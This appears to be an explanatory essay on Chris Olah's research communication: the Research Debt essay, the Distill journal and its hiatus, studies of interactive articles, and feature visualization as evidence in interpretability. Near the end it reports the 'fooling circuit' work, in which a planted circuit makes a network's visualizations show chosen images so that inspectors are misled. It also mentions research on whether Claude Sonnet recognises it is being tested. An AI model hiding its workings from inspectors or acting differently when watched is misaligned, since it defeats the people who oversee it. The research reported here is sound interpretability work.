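# Chris Olah on visual explanation and interactive research communication

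## Olah's case that explanation is part of research

Chris Olah is a machine learning researcher and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. He studies what goes on inside neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI. Since 2014 he has also argued that diagrams, careful exposition and interactive figures (diagrams on a web page that readers can query or change) are part of doing research, and that neglecting them harms a field later. He first made the case on a personal blog, and then more generally in *Research Debt* (2017), an essay he wrote with Shan Carter.

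Olah left university without a degree, and in 2012 won a Thiel Fellowship, which pays people under 20 to work on their own projects. In Toronto he joined a seminar that Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, was running to practise for a textbook on neural networks. He interned for two years at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and then took a job there. He then led interpretability research at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left with some colleagues to start Anthropic. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah attributed his early contributions to an unusual mix of skills. He said that for a while he may have been the best in the world at drawing and machine learning together, though he was not exceptional at either.

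A neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than from code written line by line. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers until the network does its task well, and the finished numbers come without an explanation. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network computes its outputs, by examining its internal parts. Olah describes his work as reverse engineering networks into algorithms that humans can understand. A network's basic unit is the neuron, which takes in numbers from the layer before it and puts out a single number, its activation. For each input, a layer's activations define a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. With two neurons, the point can be plotted on a page, but nobody can picture a space of a thousand dimensions.

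### Looking at high-dimensional data

In April 2014, Olah pointed out in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* that networks with very few neurons per layer are much easier to explore than ordinary ones. Six months later, he explained why in *Visualizing MNIST*. People reason fluently about two or three dimensions, and with some effort about four, but machine learning often needs thousands or millions, which makes even simple operations hard to follow. His remedy was to build tools, in this case methods that reduce high-dimensional data to two or three dimensions so that people can look at it.

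MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so a computer stores it as 784 brightness values, or one point in a 784-dimensional space. Olah tried one way after another of getting these points onto a screen. Plotting one pixel against another shows almost nothing. Principal components analysis, which finds the flat view that spreads the points out most, does better and still leaves a tangle. Multidimensional scaling drops the flat view and shifts the points around the page to make this cost as small as possible:

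$$C = \sum_{i \neq j} (d^{*}_{ij} - d_{ij})^2$$

Here $d^{*}_{ij}$ is the distance between two images in the original space and $d_{ij}$ is their distance on the page. A cost of zero would mean that the map preserves every distance, which is generally impossible in two dimensions. Distance in the original space is also a poor guide to how similar two images are. Olah measured two similar digits at 4.53 apart and two very different ones at 12.0, less than three times as far.

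Methods that mainly preserve which points are neighbours separate the digits better. Two examples are a graph that joins each image to its three nearest neighbours and t-SNE, a popular technique designed to keep each point close to the points most like it. On Olah's graph, a single six sat in the middle of the zeros. Its links showed that it belonged there, and the image showed a handwritten six that looks like a zero.

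Olah acknowledged that no map from many dimensions to few can keep all the structure, and he regarded the different methods as complementary. One of his t-SNE plots split the handwritten zeros into two clusters only because a group of sixes had got stuck between them. A reader who saw only that plot could have wrongly concluded that people write zeros in two distinct ways.

In *Visualizing Representations* (2015), Olah used the same tools to look inside neural networks and proposed that a visualization of high-dimensional data must let the viewer see the whole and examine single points. He called this a personal theory and joked that it was based on his "whole three months" of working on the problem. His example was a t-SNE plot of word embeddings (the lists of numbers by which a network represents words). The plot puts related words near each other, but it is close to useless if the dots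 are unlabelled. Labels that appear under the mouse pointer identify each word, but the reader still has to check several hundred dots to find the body parts. Colouring the dots by category provides the overview. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton had provided both views on paper by printing a tiny image of each digit at its position in the plot. Phrases make such a plot too cluttered, and Olah saw no good way to show them without an interactive figure.

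The best evidence in the post comes from a network that translated English into French. It turned each English sentence into one long list of numbers and produced the French from that list. Olah plotted the lists for many sentences and was surprised to find that they clustered mostly by the sentence's first word. He suggested that the network may need information about that word most because it is about to produce its first translated word, or that the first word may be the hardest because later ones can build on the words before them. He tested neither explanation, but a single plot had been enough to reveal the pattern. Olah suspected that many such surprises go unnoticed because making the plots is a nuisance.

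Olah thought ordinary statistics could not do the same job. He wrote that fitting standard statistical models to data this complicated was like describing clouds as ovals. He returned to the point in a 2024 essay on qualitative research.

In a discussion of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a blog post that built on his own of April 2014, Olah wrote that he had tried hard to understand networks through topology, the study of what stays the same when a shape stretches or bends, but had made little progress. He had found it more useful to think of concepts as directions in a network, and of connected concepts as forming circuits. He was retreating from one theory of what the pictures would show, which does not reduce the need for visual tools. It does mean that very attractive pictures can accompany an approach that does not get far.

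### Research debt

By 2017 Olah had widened the claim from neural networks to research in general. *Research Debt*, which is mainly his writing with Carter's illustrations, opens by comparing research to climbing a mountain. A newcomer climbs through everything that earlier researchers found and adds a few stones at the top, which makes the climb longer for the next person. People take pride in the climb, but Olah and Carter think outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks could serve as staircases and make it massively easier. They call the missing explanatory work a debt, after technical debt, programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and cause trouble later.

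They list four forms of it, and Raemon (2020), in *Distillation & Pedagogy*, later copied the list into the AI Alignment Forum's wiki:

- Poor exposition: an important idea has no good explanation, and everyone has to struggle through it alone.
- Undigested ideas: an idea is still in the rough state in which somebody found it, without the analogies and language that would make it easy.
- Bad abstractions and notation: a field gets stuck with its first attempt. Olah and Carter's examples are the convention that extra electrons make an object negative, and the choice of π as the circle constant.
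- Noise: papers arrive in a flood, and a reader has to fight with many of them to extract a one-sentence summary. Olah and Carter think this is the main way experts feel the debt.

Interpretive labour, the effort it takes to get an idea understood, ties these together. The explainer and the audience share this effort, so the less one does, the more the other has to do. The split matters little with an audience of one but a great deal with a large audience, because the explainer does their share once and every reader does theirs separately.

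Olah and Carter consider a field of N people who all want to understand one another's work. Each person spends an effort *a* on explaining their own ideas and *b* on understanding each colleague, for a total of about *a* + *bN*. Across the group, explaining takes *aN* and understanding takes about *bN*². Olah also told 80,000 Hours that as a field grows, the effort of explaining rises linearly while the effort of understanding rises quadratically.

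This limits how large a field can grow. Suppose, with invented figures, that each researcher has 400 hours a year for explaining their own work and understanding other people's. If they spend 40 hours explaining and need 4 hours to understand each colleague's work, they can keep up with 90 colleagues. If everyone spends 80 hours explaining instead, and that halves the time needed to understand each colleague's work, they can keep up with 160. Beyond that limit, people specialise to cope and lose touch with most of their colleagues' work, and the field fragments.

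The trade-off also applies to a single article. Suppose 40 extra hours of writing save each reader 15 minutes. After 160 readers, the time saved equals the extra time spent writing. In Olah and Carter's own, more extreme example, more than 100,000 people read Olah's average blog post, so saving each reader one second saves about 28 hours in total, which they round up to 30.

Diagrams are one way to lower *b*. Olah suggested to 80,000 Hours that an expert reading their own draft, unlike other readers, has already memorised the terms and knows why the hard parts are worth the trouble. When readers complain, the expert adds detail, which fills up the readers' working memory (about seven items, as Olah understands it) and makes the draft worse. A diagram reduces the load on memory by laying the pieces out in space. Notes on an equation, reminders in the margin and cutting unnecessary technical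 terms also reduce it. Olah offered this as a hypothesis and added that he is not a psychologist.

Olah also argues that explanation is part of research itself, as well as a service to it. He and Carter describe notations, abstractions and visualizations as "user interfaces for ideas". People think with them as well as learn from them, so a better one helps experts as well as newcomers. Failing to explain an idea well is often a sign of not understanding it well. A good explanation also often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. Olah and Carter call this work research distillation. They conclude that a field cannot leave it to one textbook author, who would spread their energy too thin, or to people without expertise.

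Olah and Carter assert the transformation more than they demonstrate it. Their notation examples are weak support, since replacing π with a constant twice as large would tidy many formulas but change no theorem. The 2015 translation plot is better support, because trying to make something visible produced a new finding, but Olah was investigating a new network then, not explaining a known result. Lucy Keer, who had left academic physics after a thesis, went further in *Research debt, double distilled* (2017), claiming that criss-crossing old territory is itself a valid route to original research. She gives no worked example either. The claim seems plausible to anyone who has found a mistake while preparing a lecture, but how often it holds is unclear.

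Much of this predates the essay, whose references include Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s wanted computers to augment human intellect; Bret Victor, a designer of interactive media; Nielsen, who had run the Toronto seminar; and the mathematician William Thurston. Victor gave Olah the idea of a tool that fits the world to human senses. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there may be thoughts human brains cannot think. Victor replied that people cannot hear ultrasound either, but can connect a microphone to an oscilloscope and see it, and that tools might do the same for unthinkable thoughts. Nielsen persuaded Olah, partly through notes on Victor's work, to take interactive visualization seriously for deep learning.

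Olah retells Thurston's warning that a researcher can kill a field by picking all the easy results and explaining none of them. Newcomers then get no credit for redoing the work and can't build on results they don't understand. In September 2026, 25 Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, made a related complaint about AI companies in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called solving problems only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

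### Who reads, and who pays

This calculation depends heavily on the number of readers. With 50 readers, the 40 extra hours in the example save only twelve and a half hours of reading time. Olah's own figures come from an unusually large readership. He told 80,000 Hours that people had read his tutorial on LSTMs, a type of network for sequences such as text, several million times. He also thinks the benefit of improving an explanation is non-linear, because one that is merely as good as the others attracts a share of the readers, while one that is better than all of them can attract nearly everybody. This is a good reason to polish an explanation that is likely to become the best, but a much weaker reason to polish an ordinary paper on a narrow topic, which may never reach the 160 readers needed to make up for the extra hours.

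Counting readers can overstate the value of a better explanation, since saving a hundred thousand people one second each isn't worth much to any of them. The formula can also understate the value, because it assumes that every reader eventually understands and only the time varies, when a bad explanation makes many people give up. It also treats all readers alike, though twenty readers in a position to use the research could justify the 40 hours. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Distillation and research debt* argues that research generally has to reach the right people to be useful, so work on preventing disease may be useless unless the people who write the policies understand it.

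The writer spends the 40 hours, but the people who save time as a result are strangers. Most articles on Olah's blog took between 50 and 200 hours, which a researcher under pressure to publish could have spent on another result. Keer argues that the writer need not spend so long, because current explanations are poor enough that half-decent notes, tidied up and put online, already help. She is probably right about the notes, but they are far from the transformed ideas and interactive figures that Olah and Carter had in mind.

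In Olah and Carter's experience, most good researchers do not find it worthwhile to divert energy from pursuing results to explaining them. They doubted the cynical explanation, that researchers like their work to look hard. They also found that people who would love to explain things lack a career path, places to learn and role models, because colleagues do not count the work as a real contribution. Eight years later, Oderinwale (2025) describes much the same obstacle in *Distilling Research at Scale*, writing that academics are often too busy for anything that does not advance their careers, while research is produced faster than it is explained. Olah and Carter set out to make explanation count as academic work, starting with Distill, the journal that published their essay.

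## Distill, the journal for explanations (2017 to 2021)

On 20 March 2017 Olah announced on his blog that he did not plan to write more deep learning articles there and would instead co-edit Distill, a new online journal, with Shan Carter. People had read the blog's articles more than two million times, and some university courses used them. But Olah had grown insecure about the work, because explaining other people's discoveries often felt illegitimate compared with making new ones. He had met other researchers with the same worry, and he hoped a journal would give such work legitimacy.

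He also had practical reasons. Most of the credit for a personal blog goes to its owner, which is bad for collaboration, whereas a journal lists every author at the top. The blog's success had also become a burden, because each post had to live up to the earlier ones and Olah felt that writing there about other things he cared about, such as animal welfare, would abuse readers' attention.

### How the journal worked

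Carter and Olah, the journal's editors, both worked at Google Brain. Their launch post, *Distill* (2017), named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research as collaborators. Nielsen, a member of the steering committee, wrote his own launch post, also called *Distill* (2017). In it, he hoped that readers would be able to change a model inside an article, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately.

Distill published articles as web pages instead of PDFs, but in most other ways it copied ordinary journals so that academics would recognise it as one. Each article had a DOI, a permanent identifier used for citations, and appeared in Google Scholar. Distill asked reviewers to judge the quality of communication as well as the science. Reviewers commented on GitHub, a site where programmers track changes to code, and the journal made their comments public when the article came out. The editors warned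 authors that a good article often took more than 100 hours.

Distill's *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* also advertised $10,000 prizes for outstanding explanations, and Olah contributed $25,000 of his own money to the fund. In August 2018, the editors reported in *Distill Update 2018* that they had received 59 entries and given no awards. Some entries were lecture series many hours long, which they had no good way to judge, and they admitted they had been perfectionists. They set themselves a new deadline of Thanksgiving 2018.

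The plan assumed that publishing explanations and interactive articles in a journal would earn their authors academic credit, and that more people would then make them. This would work only if universities and employers valued journal publication, and if the lack of it was what held authors back.

Distill's early numbers were encouraging. By August 2018 it had drawn over a million readers, and its 12 papers averaged 23 citations each. The editors calculated that this would put it in the top 2% of indexed journals, but they called the comparison somewhat unfair because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential papers. The citations show that researchers used the articles, but not that hiring committees counted them when judging candidates.

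### An article with sliders

Goh's *Why Momentum Really Works* (2017) is a good example of the form. Its subject is how training reduces a network's error. The simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction. Momentum adds a short-term memory, so that the search moves less like a walker and more like a heavy ball:

$$z^{k+1} = \beta z^{k} + \nabla f(w^{k}), \qquad w^{k+1} = w^{k} - \alpha z^{k+1}$$

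Here $w^k$ is the position after $k$ steps, $\nabla f$ is the slope of the error, and $z$ is the accumulated movement. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how much of the earlier movement carries over. With $\beta = 0$ this is plain gradient descent. The article opens with a contour map and a slider for each of the two settings, so the reader can adjust them and watch the path change.

Goh then works with a bowl-shaped function, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The error splits into independent components, and each step of gradient descent multiplies a component by $1 - \alpha\lambda_i$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\lambda_i$ is how sharply the bowl curves in that direction. One figure has three components, with curvatures of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and a slider for the step size. At a step size of 1, the sharpest component disappears in a single step, while the shallowest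 keeps 99% of its error. A larger step helps the shallow component but makes the sharp one overshoot. At about 1.98, both shrink by 2% a step, which is the best gradient descent can do here. Above 2, the sharp component grows at every step and gradient descent diverges.

A later figure adds the momentum slider. Goh's formulas give the best settings as a step size of about 3.3 and a momentum of about 0.67. In the long run, the error shrinks by 18% a step, so cutting it a hundredfold takes about 23 steps instead of 230. Plain gradient descent would diverge at that step size, but momentum raises the limit on step size from 2 to $2 + 2\beta$, or about 3.34. The reader can also see a drawback, which is that the error now ripples as it falls.

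A static plot could show any one of these runs, but the reader can drag the sliders to see how the settings depend on each other and find the point where a run stops converging. On paper this would take a grid of plots, and the author would have to guess which settings readers would want to see. But Goh also includes a single map of the convergence rate for every pair of settings, which shows much of the same information.

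According to Distill's editors, turning this way of thinking into a working diagram also showed Goh that it was incomplete, because momentum affected the components in ways he had not expected. This is a better example of explanation improving an idea than any in *Research Debt*, although the editors give it only one sentence.

Carter completely redesigned many of Goh's interactive figures, Olah edited everything from the structure to the alignment of the equations, and an anonymous reviewer caught two non-trivial errors.

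### Whether interaction helps readers

In 2020 Distill published a review of the field, *Communicating with Interactive Articles*. Fred Hohman, who co-wrote it, told Storybench that the techniques give a "moderate boost in information retention". The review gathers theory and earlier findings from education, journalism and visualization, and it acknowledges that few people had evaluated whether interactive articles work. In *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, Conlen, another co-author of the review, pointed to a lack of evidence about how people use them in practice. *ViviDoc* (2026), which presents a system for generating interactive documents with AI, overstates the evidence when it cites the review to support its statement that studies "confirm" significant gains in comprehension.

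*Tell don't just show*, by Sarma and Kay, is the clearest test of interaction on its own. They made four versions of each of four professionally made data graphics, with or without a guiding narrative and with or without free exploration. Online participants answered ten true-or-false questions. The narrative raised the chance of a correct answer by about 10 percentage points. Exploration raised it by 2.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.0, so the true effect could be zero.

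Health research has had similar results. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) reviews 181 studies of graphics about health risks, only 24 of which included any animation or interaction. Those 24 gave no strong evidence of an advantage over static pictures, and in a few cases people did worse. *Advances in Healthcare Human Factors and Informatics* describes a study of flu vaccination dashboards in which interaction could lower recall, particularly among older adults, while explanatory text improved it.

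Two recent experiments are larger. In *Either Or*, Poehls, Meuschke and colleagues (2025) gave 622 people either an interactive article or a video about climate models. Average scores on a 20-question quiz were 14.9 for the article and 15.1 for the video, and they were still about equal a week later. How much readers clicked was unrelated to their scores. The comparison is weakened because the researchers dropped a fifth of the article's readers for rushing, but only about one in twenty of the video's viewers. The study also had no version of the article without interaction.

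In *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies*, Méndez and Such (2026) divided 454 people among five formats, including plain text and a page whose graphics unfold as the reader scrolls. The scrolling group found their version clearer, more engaging and less effort to read than the text group found theirs, but the two groups understood the policy about equally well.

An interactive page could feel clearer without leaving people better informed. *exploRNN* (2020) tested an interactive explainer about neural networks and found that people who learned from text recalled terms better. The researchers suggested that a smooth, step-by-step environment might give an "illusion of knowing", or that people might have more practice with text.

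Some evidence does favor interactive explanation. *Learning From Science News via Interactive and Animated Data Visualizations* (Greussing, Kessler and Boomgaarden, 2020) tracked the eyes of 45 readers and found that interactive and animated graphics engaged them most. The best result for the Distill approach comes from *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool that lets a reader pick a number and see every step of a proof worked out for it, including where the proof breaks if the number violates an assumption. Sixteen computer science students used the tool for one pair of theorems and a written proof with an AI chatbot for another. Their answers to comprehension questions averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 without it, but they were no better with the tool at putting the steps of a proof in order.

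This is much closer to what Goh's readers do than taking a quiz about a news graphic. But the study had only sixteen students and four theorems, and some of the questions tested the kind of reasoning from examples that the tool makes easy. None of these experiments compared a Distill article with a static version of itself. A good narrative seems to help general readers remember facts more than sliders do. Interaction may well help technical readers understand a mechanism, but there is little evidence for this.

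### Critics of the journal

In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher*, published in The Scholarly Kitchen in June 2018, publishing executive Kent Anderson questioned whether Distill was a proper journal. Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organization, but Anderson could find no record that it was a separate legal entity, and Google owned its web domain. He counted 26 authors, of whom 21 worked at Google and 12 were Distill editors. He evidently counted people once per article, since Olah accounted for six of the 12 and Carter for five. Anderson found parts of the journal interesting, including the review on GitHub, but thought it tempting to dismiss Distill as a corporate vanity project. The editors did not answer his emails.

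Downes, a writer on education technology, replied that researchers already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishers were the ones who needed to adapt. He also noted that The Scholarly Kitchen is largely an advocacy blog for publishers. Neither point concerns editors publishing in their own journal, a problem Distill's editors responded to two months after Anderson's article. They acknowledged that conflicts of interest were common in such a small community, promised a better way to appoint independent acting editors, and said they wanted a larger team.

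In 2021 they went further and defended the practice. They argued that few people enjoy making such articles, so naturally many of those who do were editors, and that readers benefited. They had even held back several editors' articles to avoid criticism. This is a reasonable defence of the articles' value, but Anderson's complaint was about who had checked them, and only an outside editor can resolve that.

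Another worry was that the format would favour rich institutions. In *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, published two days after the launch, Mullenbach (2017) welcomed the journal but pointed out that companies can more easily hire people to explain and visualize research. He also mentioned a concern that a better explanation could "steal" citations from the original paper. Distill partly addressed the gap in resources with free help from its editors, who spent 20 to 80 hours on some articles and supplied design skills that most researchers lack. In 2018 the editors dropped this mentoring from the review policy because they could not keep it up, which left authors more dependent on their own time and colleagues.

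### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year break, which has since become indefinite. Olah drafted the announcement, *Distill Hiatus* (2021), with Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam. They no longer believed either part of the original theory. They now thought that open-minded institutions take a good article seriously wherever it appears, and that publication in a journal had not changed the minds of conservative ones. They also thought that the main obstacles for authors were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill that an article requires, rather than the lack of a venue.

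The editors gave no figures for either conclusion. The second is more convincing because editors can more easily see why authors struggle than know what hiring committees think. It also fits the journal's output, which was only 12 papers by August 2018 even though authors had a venue.

Greydanus described his experience as an author in a post about his Distill article, *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*. He called the work "Type 2 fun", neither easy nor comfortable, and he had to delete everything and start again a couple of times. He told prospective authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. His editors, including Olah, spent a lot of time teaching him. He thought the process had made him a better researcher and recommended it to others.

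For the editors, that kind of help was the journal's largest function and its biggest problem. They spent more than 50 unpaid hours on some early articles. The help often came too late, because the foundations of an article were set by the time its author submitted it. An editor who had championed an author for weeks then had to accept or reject the result. Some editors had contributed so much that authors offered them co-authorship, which would have been fair credit for the work but would have made them judges of their own paper.

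Several volunteers burned out. The editors blamed conflicting goals, such as mentoring people and rejecting them, and unattainable standards. Reviews slowed down until Distill resembled the journals it was meant to improve on. The editors worried that running Distill half-heartedly might discourage someone else from starting a better journal. They considered handing it over, but felt protective of its peculiar vision and preferred to preserve it as it was.

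The editors concluded that most authors should publish their own work. Self-publishing is quick and allows any format, and a standalone website can be neutral ground for collaborators, as the researcher David Ha and his co-authors had shown using Distill's free template. Authors can ask colleagues for comments, and the editors thought this informal review was often faster and more useful than formal review, because the authors want to make progress and the reviewers want to help someone they know. They suggested that formal review should concentrate on controversial and important papers, since reviewers had put in vastly more effort than usual when Distill published discussions of such papers.

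This is a good argument against running a journal, but a weaker one for doing without assigned reviewers. An anonymous reviewer found the two errors in Goh's article, and an author with few contacts may have no one to ask for a review. Self-publication also doesn't solve the problem the editors identified, because the article still takes 100 hours and the author no longer has someone like Carter to redraw the figures.

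AI may change that more than any publishing arrangement. Kambhamettu and colleagues used language models to turn written proofs into interactive ones. Their instructions worked without adjustment for one of their two tasks but needed several revisions for the other. So far their method suits simple undergraduate proofs, which are far simpler than a Distill article.

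## Pictures of neurons as scientific evidence

Goh's sliders illustrate mathematics that a reader could also check on paper, but in much of the research that Olah published in Distill, the pictures are part of the evidence. A typical claim is that a certain neuron in an image classifier detects curves. The evidence includes a feature visualization, which is an image that a computer generated to activate that neuron strongly.

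### Making an image for a neuron

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains the technique using InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Olah drafted most of the text and made the first version of most of the interactive diagrams.

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network. Feature visualization keeps the network fixed and adjusts an image, which usually starts as random noise. A computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

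$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \, \nabla_x a(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation for image $x$, and $\eta$ is the size of each step.

Adjusting an image solely to activate a neuron produces fine, meaningless patterns that activate it strongly but never occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert compare the result to an optical illusion for neural networks. To get a readable image, researchers have to add constraints. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or disturb the image before each adjustment. The three researchers shifted it by up to 16 pixels, resized it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Fine speckle stops activating the neuron when the image moves, but a curve or an ear mostly still activates it, so the larger shapes build up. A second model that has learned what photographs look like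 provides a much stronger constraint. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear which parts come from the neuron and which from the second model.

Searching ImageNet for the photographs that most activate a neuron is simpler than generating an image that activates it. The argument for generating one is that it should contain only what raises the activation, while photographs also include things that merely accompany the cause. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs alone may not show which of the two the neuron responds to.

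A picture of a neuron may also show only part of what activates it. One neuron's image contained eyes and the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated a varied set of images for the same neuron, some had no eyes, and they concluded that it responded mostly to fur. A photograph of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to fur also activated it. They wrote that feature visualization would never give a satisfactory understanding by itself.

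### The case for curve detectors

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wanted to study a neural network one neuron and one connection at a time, as biologists study cells. They made three claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that the connections between features form understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called the claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

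The researchers' main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different angle. Feature visualization reliably produced curves for these neurons, and the photographs that activated them most also contained curves at the expected angle. When the researchers tested artificial curves, each neuron responded only to those near its own angle. The neurons did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as the next neuron's rose.

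They also made pictures of the connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that is positive if activity in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's activation and negative if it lowers it. A curve detector takes input from simpler curve detectors at each position in a 5 by 5 grid. The weights from a simpler detector at the same angle form a curve of positive values in this grid, surrounded by small negative or zero values. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. For detectors at other angles, the pattern of weights rotates to match. Later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to things such as circles and spirals.

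Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their account of how it worked, and the hand-built circuit behaved much like the original. This is the most convincing part of the case because it depends least on interpreting pictures. Olah and colleagues conceded that the neurons might also respond to something else, but only rarely or weakly.

Some of these checks take much more effort for complicated features such as a dog's head. For those, Olah and his co-authors considered a feature visualization together with photographs "already quite a strong argument". They also described a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and called it polysemantic, meaning that it appeared to do several unrelated jobs. They used its feature visualization to rule out the possibility that it was responding to "some subtle shared feature".

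### Testing the pictures on people

If a feature visualization shows what a neuron responds to, people who have seen one should be able to predict the neuron's behaviour. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that activated a unit most and least, and then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations as references and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs. With photographs they were also more confident and almost four seconds faster when they answered correctly. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance.

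A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and those who knew the technique did no better than the others. With one reference image, the scores were 65% for generated images and 73% for photographs. The researchers also tried units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had picked out as especially easy to interpret, and found no significant improvement.

Participants had to judge photographs, so those who had seen photographs could compare them directly. The researchers thought this fair because people need to understand how networks handle real images. But the test leaves open whether generated images are better at showing causes, which was the main argument for using them.

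Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square patch. They placed the patch where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. The 323 participants, recruited online, had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more, which required knowing which part of the photograph mattered. They were right about 67% of the time with generated images for reference and 60% with no reference images. With photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and generated images, they were right 66% or 67% of the time.

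These results count against the idea that generated images give viewers special insight into causes. They are less relevant to the curve detectors, because Olah and colleagues had several other kinds of evidence and had spent thousands of hours on the network, while the participants spent several seconds on each question.

Geirhos and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that feature visualizations can be faked. They added a small "fooling circuit" to a network, which made its visualizations show whatever they chose, including the Mona Lisa, while the network classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as before. This works because feature visualization starts from noise and produces images that look little like photographs, so a network can process the two differently. Nobody suspects InceptionV1 of containing such a circuit, but an inspector using feature visualizations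 to check another company's model would have to consider the possibility.

Researchers who study language models had a similar experience with pictures of attention. An attention head is a part of a language model that passes information between words, and researchers can draw the strength of each link as a line. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts that some heads in early drawings appeared to link verbs to their objects. In later experiments, very different attention patterns could lead to the same predictions, and removing the words with the most attention often changed little. Researchers therefore started switching heads off to see what changed. Kadem and Zheng still find the drawings useful for suggesting hypotheses, but not for establishing causes.

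### Olah and Jermyn's defence of looking

Olah and Jermyn (2024), in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, argue that a young field needs to look at its data in detail and that numbers can mislead at least as badly as pictures. They start with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. In each, *x* averages 9, *y* averages 7.5 and the correlation between the two is about 0.82. On a graph, the first is a loose line and the second is a smooth arc. The third is a straight line with one stray point, and the fourth is a vertical column with one point far to the right. A researcher who saw only the averages and correlations would think the four data sets were alike.

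Researchers in mature fields know what their standard measurements mean, but interpretability researchers often have to invent their own. Olah and Jermyn complain about papers in which researchers define a number, declare that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very rigorously. The graphs and error bars look scientific, but they don't help if the number doesn't track the property.

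Their example is a mistake their own team made while working on dictionary learning, which trains a second network to split a model's activations into separate features. The team tried a new training penalty called tanh regularization, and the summary statistics looked promising. The researchers discovered that these statistics were misleading only when they later inspected the features.

Olah and Jermyn also think that a single number can help decide between a few known hypotheses but is little use for finding new ones. A physicist in the 1800s who tried to explain why the Sun shines would not have considered nuclear reactions. Researchers prefer summary statistics partly because the usual tools, such as line plots, require them. Showing richer data takes custom, often interactive software. They compare this to early chemistry, which depended on custom glassware that many chemists made themselves.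 The comparison extends Olah's older view of visualizations as tools for thinking and implies that building them is part of a scientist's job.

To tell whether a pattern in a picture is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern so detailed that it must come from the thing under study rather than from noise or the measurement. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, he did not need error bars, because no flaw in a lens would produce an image of cells. It would not have mattered if he had looked at hundreds of uninteresting specimens first. Olah and Jermyn make the same argument about the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors.

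They also warn about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In some of these maps, most of the impressive detail comes from the input image. Before relying on a pattern as evidence about the network, a researcher has to rule out every other source. For a feature visualization, those sources include the constraints that made it readable.

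Even a genuine signal of structure shows only that some structure exists. Olah and Jermyn define it as structure that counts "even if we don't understand it", and they accept that people could argue about what the curve detectors' weights mean. In the fooling circuit example, the Mona Lisa is certainly not noise, and it comes from inside the altered network, but it shows nothing about how the neuron responds to photographs.

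### Measuring progress on tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It now preferred to work directly on problems that matter for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, and to measure progress on proxy tasks, measurable stand-ins for those problems. The team urged other researchers to do the same.

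In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave the example of Anthropic's research into whether its Claude Sonnet model could recognise that it was being tested. A simple method, steering the model by adjusting its activations directly, had worked better than more complex ones. On this view, researchers should judge an explanation by whether it helps them do something.

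Olah and Jermyn already concede part of this in their essay. They support quantitative work where appropriate, and they expect it to grow out of qualitative work as the field matures, much as the discovery of cells eventually led to blood counts. They admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. Their complaint about badly chosen numbers applies to proxy tasks too, since a team can get better at a task that has little to do with its real goal.

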